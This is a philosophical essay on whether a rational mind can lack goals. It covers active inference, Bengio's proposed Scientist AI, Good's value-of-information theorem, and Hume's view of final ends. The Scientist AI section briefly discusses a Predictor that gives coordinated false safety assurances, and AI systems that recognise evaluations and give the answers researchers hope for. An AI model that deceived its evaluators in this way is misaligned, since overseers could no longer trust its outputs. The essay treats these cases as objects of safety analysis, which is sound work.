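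Willoughby (2022), in *Embedded Epistemic Instrumentalism*, accepts that people sometimes have no reason to believe the truth. He compares accuracy to health. Few people want health for its own sake all the time, but they nearly always have reason to look after it because it helps with nearly everything else they want. He calls this an *embedded goal*. A child playing his first game of chess has an embedded goal of controlling the centre of the board, even if he has never heard of the idea, because doing so will help him win. On this view, people nearly always have reason to believe the truth, and Kelly's strangest examples may be exceptions.

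### What people say about the cases

Both sides rely on a sense that Kelly ought to believe what he has evidence for. In *Normativity in cases of Epistemic Indifference*, Müller and Díaz tested whether non-philosophers share it. In their first study, 189 Americans each read one of three stories. In one, Nancy doesn't care what the official drink of Delaware is, but a reliable friend grabs her by the shoulders and tells her it is milk. In another, a woman passes a sign saying which family donated a tree. In the third, a woman overhears two strangers settling a bet about an entry in a telephone directory.

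Many participants didn't accept the stories as told. When asked four questions about the set-up, 109 of the 189 gave at least one answer that conflicted with it. For example, 69 said the character preferred true beliefs to false ones on the subject, although she was supposed to be indifferent. The proportions were almost the same in a second study, where 174 of 301 new participants gave at least one conflicting answer and 106 said the character preferred the truth. So more than a third of people in each study thought that someone with no interest in a fact would still rather be right about it than wrong.

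The main analysis left out participants who didn't accept that the character was indifferent or that her information was reliable. The remaining participants mostly agreed with Kelly. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, their average agreement that the character ought to believe the fact was about 5.5 in the first study and 5.6 in the second.

Müller and Díaz also asked about possible explanations. People who thought the character ought to believe the fact also tended to think that she *should* prefer to believe in line with the available information, whatever she actually preferred. The correlation was a little over 0.5 in the first study and about 0.4 in the second. This was the only explanation that predicted the main judgement when the researchers controlled for the others. Only the first study tested Schroeder's and Kornblith's ideas about later consequences, and they had almost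 no connection with that judgement.

Müller and Díaz take this to favour instrumentalists like Steglich-Petersen, who appeal to goals that people should have. The evidence for that is weak, because "She should prefer to believe in line with the information" is very close to "she ought to believe it", and somebody who thinks, like Kelly, that evidence has authority over everyone would agree with both. Müller and Díaz reply that participants agreed less with a statement of Kelly's kind of view, on which it is simply a fact that the character ought to follow the information. In the first study, this statement did average lower than the one about preferences, at 4.39 compared with 4.99. In the second study, which used new wording, it averaged higher, at 4.82 compared with 4.70.

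### Counting dust

But if the instrumentalists are right that accuracy is worth having because it helps people get other things, then a mind that wants only accuracy, and wants it for its own sake, is as unusual as a miser who wants money and never spends it. Such a mind would also have to decide which truths to want. The handout on epistemic teleology sets out Stephen Grimm's argument that both obvious answers are unsatisfactory. If only truths about interesting subjects are valuable for their own sake, we can't explain why a careless belief about a trivial subject is still unjustified. If all truths are, then so is the truth about exactly how many specks of dust are on a desk, which Grimm finds deeply implausible.

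As Grimm reads him, Ernest Sosa responds to this problem by arguing that we can judge a performance by the standards of its own domain without endorsing the domain, as one might admire a burglar's technique. Grimm objects that when we call a belief unjustified, we criticise the believer and don't merely assess her technique.

Grimm's point about dust counts against the claim that everyone ought to want every truth. It doesn't show that a mind couldn't want every truth, or that doing so would make it inconsistent. If such a mind gave all propositions equal weight, it would value an accurate belief about a speck of dust on the desk as much as one about a law of physics.

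## Systems that only predict

A mind that wants accurate beliefs still wants something, but two research programmes seem to offer a mind that has beliefs and no preferences about the world at all. *Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, describes behaviour as the reduction of surprise. "Scientist AI" is a proposed artificial system that answers questions about the world without trying to change it.

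### Surprise and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston is the main figure behind active inference. The theory measures the surprise of an observation x as −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the agent gave x in advance. With base-2 logarithms, an observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of one bit, and one with a probability of one sixteenth has four bits.

Suppose a vole hears a rustle, which could be the wind or an owl. Its belief q gives a probability to each possible cause z. The *variational free energy* of that belief is:

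F(q, x) = KL(q ‖ p(z | x)) − log p(x)

The first term measures how far q is from the probabilities the vole would reach by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given evidence. This term is zero if the two match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never lower than surprise. The vole can't undo the rustle, so it can reduce F only by bringing its belief closer to the Bayesian one. Levine explains that this takes less computation than applying the rule exactly, because the vole can search among simple beliefs instead of summing over every possible cause.

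So far this is a theory of perception, but the vole can also choose what it observes next. According to *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020), agents act to make their future sensations consistent with their model. This leads to the *dark room problem*. If an agent wants only unsurprising observations, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because it will always know what comes next. As *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) points out, it would stay even if exploring gave it a better chance of survival.

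The usual reply is that animals have built-in expectations of eating, moving and keeping warm, so a vole starving in the dark would be very surprised. *Active inference* (2019) describes the agent's ultimate "goal" as persisting over time with a coherent phenotype, which means roughly the body and habits typical of its kind. Formal versions of the theory represent these expectations by a *goal distribution* g, which gives a high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive. The agent chooses the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*:

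Expected free energy = average of −log g(x) − expected information about the world

Suppose the vole can stay in its burrow, where it will see only darkness, or go to a field, where it is equally likely to find food or bare ground. Its goal distribution assigns a probability of 1/2 to food, 1/8 to bare ground, 1/16 to darkness and the rest to other observations.

| | Burrow | Field |
|---|---|---|
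| Average surprise, judged by the vole's own predictions | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Average surprise, judged by the goal distribution | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Expected information | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Expected free energy | 4 bits | 1 bit |

The vole should stay in the burrow if it follows its own predictions, but go to the field if it minimises expected free energy. This solves the dark room problem, but the goal distribution looks very much like a set of preferences. Levine shows how to translate between them. If the utility of an observation is log g(x), then darkness has a utility of −4, food −1 and bare ground −3, and minimising the surprise term is the same as maximising expected utility. Conversely, any bounded utility function over observations can be written as a goal distribution. A paperclip collector, for example, would "expect" to see paperclips. The information term adds a preference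 for learning.

The goal distribution is hard to defend as a real expectation, because a prediction should change when the evidence goes against it. If the vole has found no food for ten days, it should predict that it will find none tomorrow, but it will keep searching only if the goal distribution still favours food. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) notes that this distribution usually stays constant during a run, although the notation suggests that it belongs to the agent's model of the world, and calls this a problem of dual meaning. Some researchers replace the goal distribution with an ordinary reward function, as *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes.

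In other versions, the agent learns its preferences. In simulations in *Active inference*, agents that started without clear preferences were drawn by novelty to explore, and then came to prefer the outcomes they had experienced. But an agent that had only ever found darkness would presumably learn to prefer it, and its stay in the dark room would count as a success under the theory.

So an active inference agent still has preferences. The theory's account of perception is a more promising model of a system without them, because a system that only revised its beliefs, and never chose what to observe, would need no goal distribution.

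### The parts of Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed such a system in *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argued that it could be highly intelligent without being an agent, because it would lack goals and would have few ways of acting. The original design had a model of the world and an inference engine, which used the model to answer questions. Bengio's non-profit organisation, LawZero, has since developed it further. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the current version, which works as follows:

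1. *Contextualisation* labels the training data. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it.
2. The *Predictor* estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its target is P₀(y | x, D), the probability of y given x and the data D, starting from a broad set of initial probabilities P₀.
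3. The *Explainer* suggests hypotheses that bear on the question, and the Predictor judges how probable they are. If the record is that a company called its product safe, one of these hypotheses must be that the product is safe.
4. The *Scaffold* is ordinary code that decides whether to release the answer. It uses the Predictor as a *Guardrail*, to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of harm.

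In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. The Guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the Scaffold withholds it.

### Reasons to expect no goals

Language models learn from text by people who were trying to persuade, impress or deceive someone, and Bengio and colleagues think a model can pick up such aims by imitation. Contextualisation should reduce this risk because, when the Predictor learns that a salesman made a promise, it has to explain why he made it but gets no reward for talking like him.

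Feedback about results can also give a system goals. Under the rule of *consequence invariance*, developers may not reward a Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after it gives its answers. They may still include what happened in the data for a later version. Businesses would find this rule hard to follow because they normally keep the products that worked out well for them.

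Even without such feedback, a dangerous Predictor might arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because serious harm would require many false assurances of safety that all fitted together. They prove that, under their assumptions:

Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Possible Predictors are grouped by how well they score in training, and R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group before training starts. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

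The theorem is only as reassuring as the estimates of C and R, and Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small but don't measure them. The claim that C is small seems more doubtful. A system that can predict what a confidence trickster will do has learned how confidence tricks work, so training for accuracy might make dangerous Predictors much more common than they were at the start of training. Bengio and colleagues reply that nothing in the training would reward the system for using this knowledge on anyone. They admit that the Predictor could have internal beliefs that it can't express in words, and that their result doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

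The proposal is also still mostly a design. The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished method. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA for training and testing the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* reported in November that the first working products were due in 2027. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April, mentioned critics who doubt that the approach is technically solid and think it may arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable, but recommends combining the Predictor with other controls that don't all depend on it.

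### Forecasts that come true because somebody made them

LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict how the team will do in the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then losing on purpose. A system that only makes forecasts can have the same opportunity if people act on its forecasts.

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 50%. If the forecast is higher, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure is 99%. Forecasts of 10% and 99% would then both be correct. But the Brier score penalizes a forecast by the squared gap between it and the outcome. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the 99% forecast. A system rewarded for its accuracy after publication would therefore learn to forecast the collapse, because that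 forecast makes the outcome more predictable.

Consequence invariance removes this reward, because the Predictor's score depends only on a fixed set of past data. The system can still answer the question "If you published a forecast of q, how likely would the bank be to fail?" The Scaffold then looks for a forecast that would remain correct after publication:

q = Q(the bank fails | the system publishes q)

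Here Q is the Predictor's estimate. Both 10% and 99% satisfy the equation, so another criterion is needed to choose between them. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores the consequences, such as choosing the forecast that commits the least about the future. On the natural reading this is 10%, because it is closer to 50%. But if the two correct forecasts had been 1% and 90%, the same rule would have chosen 90% and probably ruined the bank. Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold choose the safer forecast by explicit rules that people can inspect. This seems better, but somebody has to decide that bank failures are bad, and that preference is now in the Scaffold.

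Sometimes no forecast is correct, as with the boss who promotes Alice only if she doubts that he will. The Scaffold can then publish whichever forecast is least wrong. All of this depends on the Predictor accurately predicting what would happen if it gave a different answer, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that ensuring this remains an open problem.

### Choosing questions and acting on answers

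A scientist also has to decide what to study. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine two theories that fit all past observations equally well. Their system would average the two theories' predictions and do nothing more, since it has no desire to find out which is right. The system could still help design an experiment. If one theory gave a 90% chance of a positive result and the other gave 10%, the experiment would distinguish them much better than one for which both gave 50%. But a person would have to decide to study this question rather than, say, how many specks of dust are on a desk.

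The same choice comes up in training, where developers have to decide which errors matter most because no real system has enough computing power to be accurate about everything. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier has a preference if someone artificially doubles the weight of one class. By that standard, a limited Predictor probably couldn't be completely neutral, although its developers would choose the weights, and those weights needn't give it any desire to change the world.

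*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system can't learn what causes what from observations alone. If two things occur together, either might cause the other, or a third thing might cause both. To find out which, one must make causal assumptions or intervene. One reader replied that some assumptions are easy to come by, such as that causes generally precede effects. The Predictor can also learn from experiments people have already done. It would depend on people to run new ones, which may make it slower than an AI that can experiment for itself.

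It is also easy to turn a predictor into an agent. A short program could use the predictor to get the probability that Nora catches her train if she takes the bus, do the same for the taxi, and book whichever has the higher probability. Bengio described essentially this method to Wiblin, and said that the next stage of his research would be an agent with the same kind of safety guarantees. The 2026 paper does not cover the safety of such agents. Even if no one turns the predictor into an agent, its answer to a question could be dangerous. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* points out that an answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building an AI agent to do it.

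A predictor can become part of an agent, but the two still seem to differ. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a critic observed that a system trained only to classify chess moves by quality would become a player as soon as people treated its outputs as moves. Another participant answered that a dangerous agent chooses its outputs to bring about a result, even if people try to prevent it. A truthful predictor's answers don't depend on what people will do with them. This distinction seems right. If we decided always to play the move with the lowest rating, the classifier would give the same ratings and lose. A system that chose its ratings in order to win would give its best moves the lowest ratings. The classifier and the program that plays its moves form an agent together, but the classifier alone has no goal of winning.

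### Being accurate and wanting to be accurate

LawZero writes that the Predictor has "a single overarching aim", to model the world accurately, and also that it doesn't care about the consequences of its answers. These statements are compatible if the aim belongs to its developers. A *training objective* is the score that developers use to adjust a system, and it need not become a goal of the system.

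Levine warns against assuming that a system trained to earn a reward will seek that reward in use, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose developers reward a game-playing program for reaching a coin that is always at the right-hand end of the screen. The program may learn only to go right, and ignore the coin when somebody moves it. Similarly, training for accuracy could produce any of three systems, which could all answer ordinary questions identically: one that answers accurately but has no goals, one that has accuracy as its goal, or one that pursues another goal and answers accurately for as long as that helps.

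Emily's walk through the Garden of Epistemic Imps suggests a way to distinguish the first two. Researchers could tell a system that a false answer to one question would make the next ten much easier. A system that aimed for the best total score would give the false answer. A system that only estimated probabilities would still give its estimate for that question, because its training would have graded its beliefs rather than the effects of stating them. This is the earlier distinction between states and acts.

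Forecasts like the one about the bank would provide another test. Researchers could give the system 20 unrelated cases, each with two correct forecasts, and let it choose between them. A system with no tendency either way would have about a one-in-a-million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of choosing the more predictable outcome every time. Bengio and colleagues regard a pattern that would almost never happen without aiming as the statistical sign of an intention. But a simple rule for breaking ties could produce the same pattern, so researchers would need to vary the cases. They could also offer the system a chance to give up something in exchange for new evidence. A mind that wanted the truth would often accept, while Fornasiere and colleagues' system would have no reason to.

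These tests are less reliable for detecting a system that has some other goal, because it could recognise a test and give the answers researchers hoped for. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that existing AI systems can already tell when people are evaluating them. Researchers would therefore also have to check whether any internal state that tracks the results of a system's answers affects what it says.

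## A mind that wants nothing except to be rational

The second reading of "a rational mind has no goal beyond rationality" is about a mind that wants nothing except to be rational and has to make its own choices, unlike a predictor without goals, which leaves the choices to other people. This could describe either a mind that meets every standard of rationality and wants nothing at all, or one whose only final goal is its own rationality.

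### An agent indifferent to everything

An agent can have coherent preferences without having a goal. Suppose it gives every outcome a utility of 5. Every option then has an expected utility of 5, whatever the probabilities, so the agent is indifferent between all of them. Its preferences still satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They are complete because the agent ranks every pair of options as equally good, and transitive because every comparison comes out the same way. They satisfy continuity because any mixture of two outcomes is as good as a third, and independence because mixing the same third lottery into two options leaves them equally good.

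Money pumps don't threaten this agent either. A trader could take everything the agent owned, but the agent would be no worse off by its own standards. None of its strategies is dominated, because no other strategy could improve anything it cares about.

Savage's theorem excludes a mind that wants nothing except to be rational, because one of its axioms requires an agent to prefer some outcome to another. But Savage needed that axiom to infer an agent's probabilities from its bets, since an agent that doesn't care about the prize may bet on anything. It would be odd to treat an axiom needed for measuring beliefs as a rational requirement that everyone want something.

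*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew 2024) gives each agent a tie-breaking rule, which picks one option when several have the highest expected utility. Most agents need the rule only occasionally, but an agent that wants nothing except to be rational needs it for every choice. If its rule is to take the first option it hears, it will rescue a drowning child or let her drown depending on the order of the options. If its rule is to take the option with the most paperclips, it will behave exactly like a paperclip collector. An observer could then predict its behaviour in new circumstances by assuming that it wants paperclips, and it would be hard to insist that it had no goal. A clear case of an agent without goals therefore needs a rule that ignores what the outcomes contain.

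Doing nothing is also an option, and the agent has no more reason to choose it than any other. The agent is worse off than the donkey in the old story, which starves halfway between two equal piles of hay. The donkey has a reason to eat and lacks only a reason to choose one pile over the other.

### What a forecast is worth

A rational mind might at least want to learn. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem that seems to support this idea. Under certain assumptions, free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. According to Pettigrew, Janina Hosiasson had already proved the central result in 1931, and Frank Ramsey knew of it but never published it. Torsell (2024) argues in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that later writers neglected her paper.

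Suppose Nora thinks there is a 0.4 chance of rain and can check a perfect forecast before she leaves home:

| | Rain (0.4) | Dry (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave the umbrella | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Check the forecast, then choose | 6 | 10 | 8.4 |

Without the forecast, her best expected utility is 6. With it, she takes the umbrella if rain is coming and leaves it otherwise, which gives her 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 10 = 8.4, so the forecast is worth 2.4 to her.

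Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out the proof in a few lines. Let E₁ to Eₙ be the possible answers to a question, and let max stand for the highest value that any available act *a* achieves:

Deciding now: max [P(E₁)EU(a | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ)EU(a | Eₙ)]

Learning first: P(E₁) max EU(a | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) max EU(a | Eₙ)

If Nora learns the answer before deciding, she can choose the best act for each possible answer. She could still choose the act she would have chosen without learning it, so learning first can't have a lower expected utility.

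The proof relies on several assumptions:

1. The information is free.
2. Exactly one of the possible answers is true, and Nora will learn that one.
3. She will revise her credences by Bayes's rule and then maximise expected utility.
4. Finding out the answer changes neither the state of the world nor the value of any outcome.

Even then, the theorem concerns only what she should expect, because true information can lead her to a worse outcome. In an example of Pettigrew's, the weather is equally likely to be sunny, windy or rainy. Staying indoors has a utility of 8, and going out has a utility of 14 in sunshine, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected utility of 7, so she would stay in. If she learns that it isn't raining, the expected utility of going out rises to 10 and she goes. If the day is windy, she ends up with 6 instead of 8. But finding out whether it is raining still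 raises her expected utility from 8 to about 9.3 (⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 8).

Information raises expected utility only if some possible answer would make another choice better than the agent's original one. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.1, and the forecast is right 60% of the time whatever the weather. A forecast of rain then raises the chance of rain only to about 0.14. Leaving the umbrella would still be worth about 8.6, compared with 6 for taking it, so Nora would leave it whatever the forecast, and checking gains her nothing.

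No forecast can improve the choice of the agent with constant utility, because all its options have the same utility. Its expected utility is 5 before the perfect forecast and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 5 afterwards, so the forecast is worth 0. The agent has no reason to refuse the forecast either, and paying all its money for it would be just as rational.

Pettigrew also describes a version of the theorem for accuracy, which Graham Oddie proved in 1997. Gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of your credences and very often raises it. With a credence of 0.4 in rain, Nora's expected Brier penalty on that proposition is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a perfect forecast would reduce it to 0. This gives someone who wants the truth a reason to gather evidence. An agent that wants nothing doesn't want the truth, so it lacks this reason. It could believe exactly what its evidence supported, and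 so be epistemically rational, without ever looking for more.

### When free information does harm

Good's conclusion can fail without these assumptions. Schwarz gives the example of someone who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography. If she reads a free, accurate summary that names the villain, she will enjoy the novel less and have to settle for the biography.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a psychologist knows which of two boxes you would pick without help and has put a dollar in it. Someone who has looked inside the boxes hands you a note identifying the one with the dollar, and you are 90% sure the note is right. If you read the note, you will follow it, so you can expect only 90 cents instead of the full dollar you could expect without reading it. Schwarz concludes that, under causal decision theory, you should leave the note unread.

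*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs or desires are imprecise. Suppose that, out of Nora's sight, someone has tossed a fair coin and drawn a ball from an urn of black and yellow balls in an unknown proportion. Nora can have 4 for certain, or a bet that pays 10 on heads and nothing on tails. If she follows the worst-case rule, she values the bet at 5 and takes it. But suppose she first asks whether the coin and ball "match", meaning heads with black or tails with yellow. If they match, the chance of heads equals the proportion of black balls; if they don't, it equals the proportion of yellow balls. Either proportion could be 0 for all she knows, so whichever answer she gets, she now values the bet at 0 and takes the 4.

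In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow deny that "look before you leap" is a platitude. They propose that the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way to do this. The indifferent agent has no reason to seek or avoid information in any of these cases, because it values a spoilt novel as much as an unspoilt one.

### Rationality as its own goal

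Now suppose a mind's only final goal is to be instrumentally rational. To work out what this mind should do, we need to know its goals. But its only goal is to choose effective means to its goals, which doesn't tell us what it should do.

Suppose a mind whose only goal is to choose effective means to its goal is deciding whether to stay in bed. Staying in bed achieves the goal if it is an effective means to it, and fails otherwise. Either assumption is consistent, and no fact about the bed or the mind makes one of them correct. The sentence "This sentence is true" has the same peculiarity, because we can call it true or false without contradicting ourselves. The mind's goal is consistent, but it gives the mind no basis for choosing one action over another.

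Hannah Arendt made a related complaint about people who judge everything by its usefulness and then treat usefulness itself as the purpose. She wrote that "utility established as meaning generates meaninglessness", in a passage that *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* uses as its epigraph.

The mind can escape this circle in two ways. It could have some other goal as well. Nora can want to see her sister and also take pride in planning her journeys well, because the visit determines what counts as a good plan. Or the mind could want there to be *some* goals that it serves well. This desire has content, but the surest way to satisfy it is to acquire very easy goals. The mind could make itself want to hum, and then hum, just as you could slip your partner a pill that makes her want socks.

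### Wanting to be coherent

"Wanting to be rational" could also mean wanting one's attitudes to fit together. This goal has content from the start. *Is rationality normative?* (Broome, 2007) gives examples of what rationality requires. You must not have contradictory beliefs. If you believe that it is raining, and that the snow will melt if it rains, you must believe that the snow will melt, provided it matters to you whether it does. You must also intend to do what you believe you ought to do, at least if you believe that you will do it only if you intend to. Meeting such requirements could be a mind's only final goal.

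A mind that wanted only to be rational would be strange. Most of the requirements of rationality are conditional, so the easiest way to satisfy them is to have very few attitudes. Someone with no beliefs, for example, never contradicts herself. Perhaps a mind has to do some reasoning to be rational at all, but it could keep a few beliefs about arithmetic and go over them forever. Broome's proviso makes this even easier, because a mind that cares only about its own coherence seldom has to draw a conclusion from what it believes.

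A mind that wanted only to be rational wouldn't care how it resolved a conflict between its attitudes. Suppose Nora believes that she ought to visit her sister in hospital but doesn't intend to go. She can restore coherence by deciding to go or by ceasing to believe that she ought to. If the hospital is far away and the belief is easy to drop, a mind that wanted only coherence would drop it.

Its goal would also concern only its own state. Broome, in *Practical reason*, argues that how rational you are depends only on your mind. On this view, the woman who unknowingly mixed her drink with petrol was as rational as she would have been if it had been gin. So this mind would care about the outside world only as a means to being rational. It would have a reason to avoid a blow to the head, since it must be alive to be rational, but no reason to care what happened to anyone else.

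### Is there a reason to be coherent?

None of this makes the goal impossible, but we can ask whether anybody has a reason to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes whether a person has reason to have an attitude from whether it coheres with her other attitudes. Broome compares rationality with Catholicism, which requires people not to eat meat on Fridays. We can accept that eating it breaks Catholic rules and still ask whether there is any reason to follow them.

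The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that there is no general reason to do what rationality requires. Suppose a man believes, without any grounds, that he ought to burn down his neighbour's shed. If rationality then requires him to intend to burn it, and there is always a reason to do what rationality requires, his belief has given him a reason to burn it. One can avoid this result by treating the requirement as a ban on having the belief without the intention, which he could also obey by giving up the belief. But Kolodny denies that all rational requirements work like this. He also doubts that anyone can say what the reason to be coherent would be.

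Kolodny still has to explain why incoherence feels like a mistake. Take a woman who believes that a lump in her neck gives her a conclusive reason to see a doctor, but doesn't make an appointment. She feels pressure to go. On Kolodny's account, this pressure comes from the reason she thinks the lump gives her, so she can feel it without thinking about coherence.

Broome is not convinced by Kolodny, and is inclined to think that rationality does give us reasons, but he can't find an argument for it. He considers the idea that being rational just means responding correctly to reasons. He objects that if the fish on your plate contains salmonella, you have a reason not to eat it, but you are not irrational to eat it if nothing suggests that it is contaminated.

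Broome has more hope for the idea that being rational helps people to do what they ought to do, though it doesn't help every time. If you wrongly believe that you ought not to sell your car, rationality requires you to intend to keep it, and you will probably fail to do what you ought. But having a generally rational mind may be part of the best available means of doing what one ought. Broome imagines a world in which people who believe whatever comes into their heads do better than careful reasoners, and he finds it plausible that people there have no obligation to be rational.

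Even if we ought to have rational minds, we may have no reason to satisfy each requirement of rationality. Broome compares this to a drug that cures a serious disease but makes the patient unsteady on her feet. She ought to take the drug, but that gives her no reason to be unsteady. He also tried arguing from the claim that people ought to be *fully* rational, but nobody can be, and in cases like the car a person would do better by breaking a requirement. He suggests we may still be justified in criticising an irrational person, because her lapse is evidence that she lacks a faculty she ought to have.

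Broome's best argument, if it worked, would show that rationality is worth having for the sake of other things, so it wouldn't support a mind that wanted only rationality. The view he is inclined to accept wouldn't support such a mind either, because it allows other reasons to outweigh the reason to be coherent. In his example, having contradictory beliefs might somehow prevent a war, but a mind that wanted only coherence would keep its beliefs consistent anyway.

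### Would a mind without human limits lose its desires?

Some people expect a purely rational mind to want nothing. In an online discussion of what an agent could do without the limits of human hardware and software, one participant argued that all desires rest on built-in "heuristics" and "intuitions" that nobody chose rationally. Without these, the agent might do nothing, and its makers might conclude it was broken. Another participant had expected to fall into depression after she stopped believing in objective value. She found she still cared about her comfort and the people she loved, and thought her biology had saved her. She guessed that if she could edit her own values, she would weaken them all, especially where they were inconsistent.

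Reasoning doesn't supply all of an agent's goals, as Galef also argued, but it doesn't follow that better reasoning would remove them. Other participants pointed out that a heuristic is a shortcut to something the agent already wants. A chess program uses rough rules to judge positions because it can't calculate every line to the end. With unlimited computing power, it could do without the rules, but it would still play for checkmate.

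The point about editing values fails for a similar reason. An agent needs a motive to change its values, and its only motives are its present ones. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her children would judge the pill by what she wants now, which includes having them looked after. If her values conflict, she could remove the conflict by becoming indifferent to everything, since a constant utility function is consistent. But she could also remove it by ranking her values, and consistency gives her no reason to prefer indifference.

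### Preparing for an unknown goal

A more ambitious argument tries to get a goal out of having none. Its author set it out in another online discussion, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that knows of no goal can't be sure that it has none, just as a man isn't safe merely because he knows of no threats.
2. So there may be something that it ought to achieve.
3. If there is, knowledge and power will help. If there isn't, it makes no difference what the agent does.
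4. So the agent ought to prepare for any goal, by seeking knowledge and power.

This looks like an argument from dominance:

| | Something matters | Nothing matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The agent is more likely to achieve it | No difference |
| Do nothing | The agent is less likely to achieve it | No difference |

Preparing dominates doing nothing only if the agent prefers the top left-hand cell to the one below it. The agent with constant utility has no such preference. It may be certain that something matters, and even know what it is, without caring whether it acts on that knowledge. If the agent does prefer to do what matters, it already has a final goal whose details it has yet to discover, and Good's theorem then gives it a reason to investigate. One critic made the same point by asking why the agent should care about preparing, since any answer relies on an "ought" that the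 argument was supposed to avoid.

The author replied that an outcome of infinite value might exist, and that even a tiny chance of it should then outweigh everything else. This doesn't help, because an outcome that is infinitely valuable in some other sense can still have a utility of 5 for the agent. The continuity axiom also excludes infinite utilities.

Even an agent that wants to do what matters shouldn't necessarily seek power. Critics have mentioned goals such as doing minimal harm or using as few resources as possible. An agent that thinks it probably ought to leave the world as it found it has little reason to stockpile steel.

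A companion post, *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, applies the idea to an agent that knows its goal will change. The agent wants to produce cups until New Year's Eve and paperclips after that, and the only thing it can do is start a paperclip factory. The post argues that an intelligent agent would start the factory now, because intelligence is the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes, and the agent knows which outcomes it will desire. One commenter replied that the agent doesn't desire paperclips before New Year's Eve. The author answered that the agent has nothing against them either, and that having some will be better than having none once its goal changes.

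Starting the factory in December will be better by the agent's January standards, but by its December standards, starting the factory and leaving it alone are equally good, so it may do either. If the factory used up material for even one cup, the agent would have a reason to wait. Another commenter suggested describing the agent as always having had a single goal, to make cups until the new year and paperclips afterwards. That agent should start early, but only because it already wants the later paperclips.

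The discussion also includes a parable about a crowd that must choose the best of five alternatives. A Christian and a Muslim each recommend a different one on faith, and a humanist recommends a third because it will do most for people's well-being. An existentialist tells everyone to choose for themselves, and a nihilist proposes drawing lots. Then an ordinary man says they should pick the alternative that leaves them most free to change their minds, because they may find out later which is best. This is sensible advice by Good's theorem, since keeping a choice open lets people use what they learn. But it is advice for people who want to choose the best alternative, and a crowd of agents indifferent to everything could just as well draw lots.

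## Whether reason can require or rule out final goals

Neither consistency nor the value of information gives a goal to a mind that has none. The third reading of "a rational mind has no goal beyond rationality" is that such a mind has only the ends that reason requires of every thinker. David Hume argued in 1739 that reason requires no such ends, and most later accounts of which goals are rational either build on his argument or try to refute it.

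### Hume's argument

Hume thought that reasoning does two things. It works out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and it discovers facts, especially about causes and effects. A merchant who adds up his account with a supplier learns how much would settle the debt, but the sum moves him only if he wants to settle it. Hume also thought that desires are not the kind of thing that can be mistaken. His argument runs roughly as follows:

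1. Reasoning produces only beliefs, either about how ideas are related or about matters of fact.
2. A belief moves someone to act only if she already wants something that the belief bears on.
3. So reasoning alone never moves anyone to act, and never gives her a new final goal.
4. A state of mind is contrary to reason only if it misrepresents something.
5. A desire doesn't represent anything, so it is neither true nor false, any more than thirst is.
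6. So no final desire is contrary to reason.

Hume acknowledged that people loosely call a desire unreasonable when it depends on a false belief. If a woman wants to drink petrol because she thinks it is gin, the mistake is in her belief rather than her desire.

In 1970 the philosopher Thomas Nagel attacked the second step. Suppose Nora has just had breakfast but expects to be hungry on the train, so she buys a sandwich. A follower of Hume will say that she already wants to avoid being hungry later. Nagel agreed that we can ascribe this desire to her, but he thought she might have it only because she recognises that she will have a reason to eat. Even if a desire is present whenever someone acts, it doesn't follow that the desire came first. The Humean can answer that two people could share all Nora's beliefs and only one of them buy a sandwich, so something besides belief must explain the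 difference. But the explanation might be that one of them lacks a capacity to respond to reasons.

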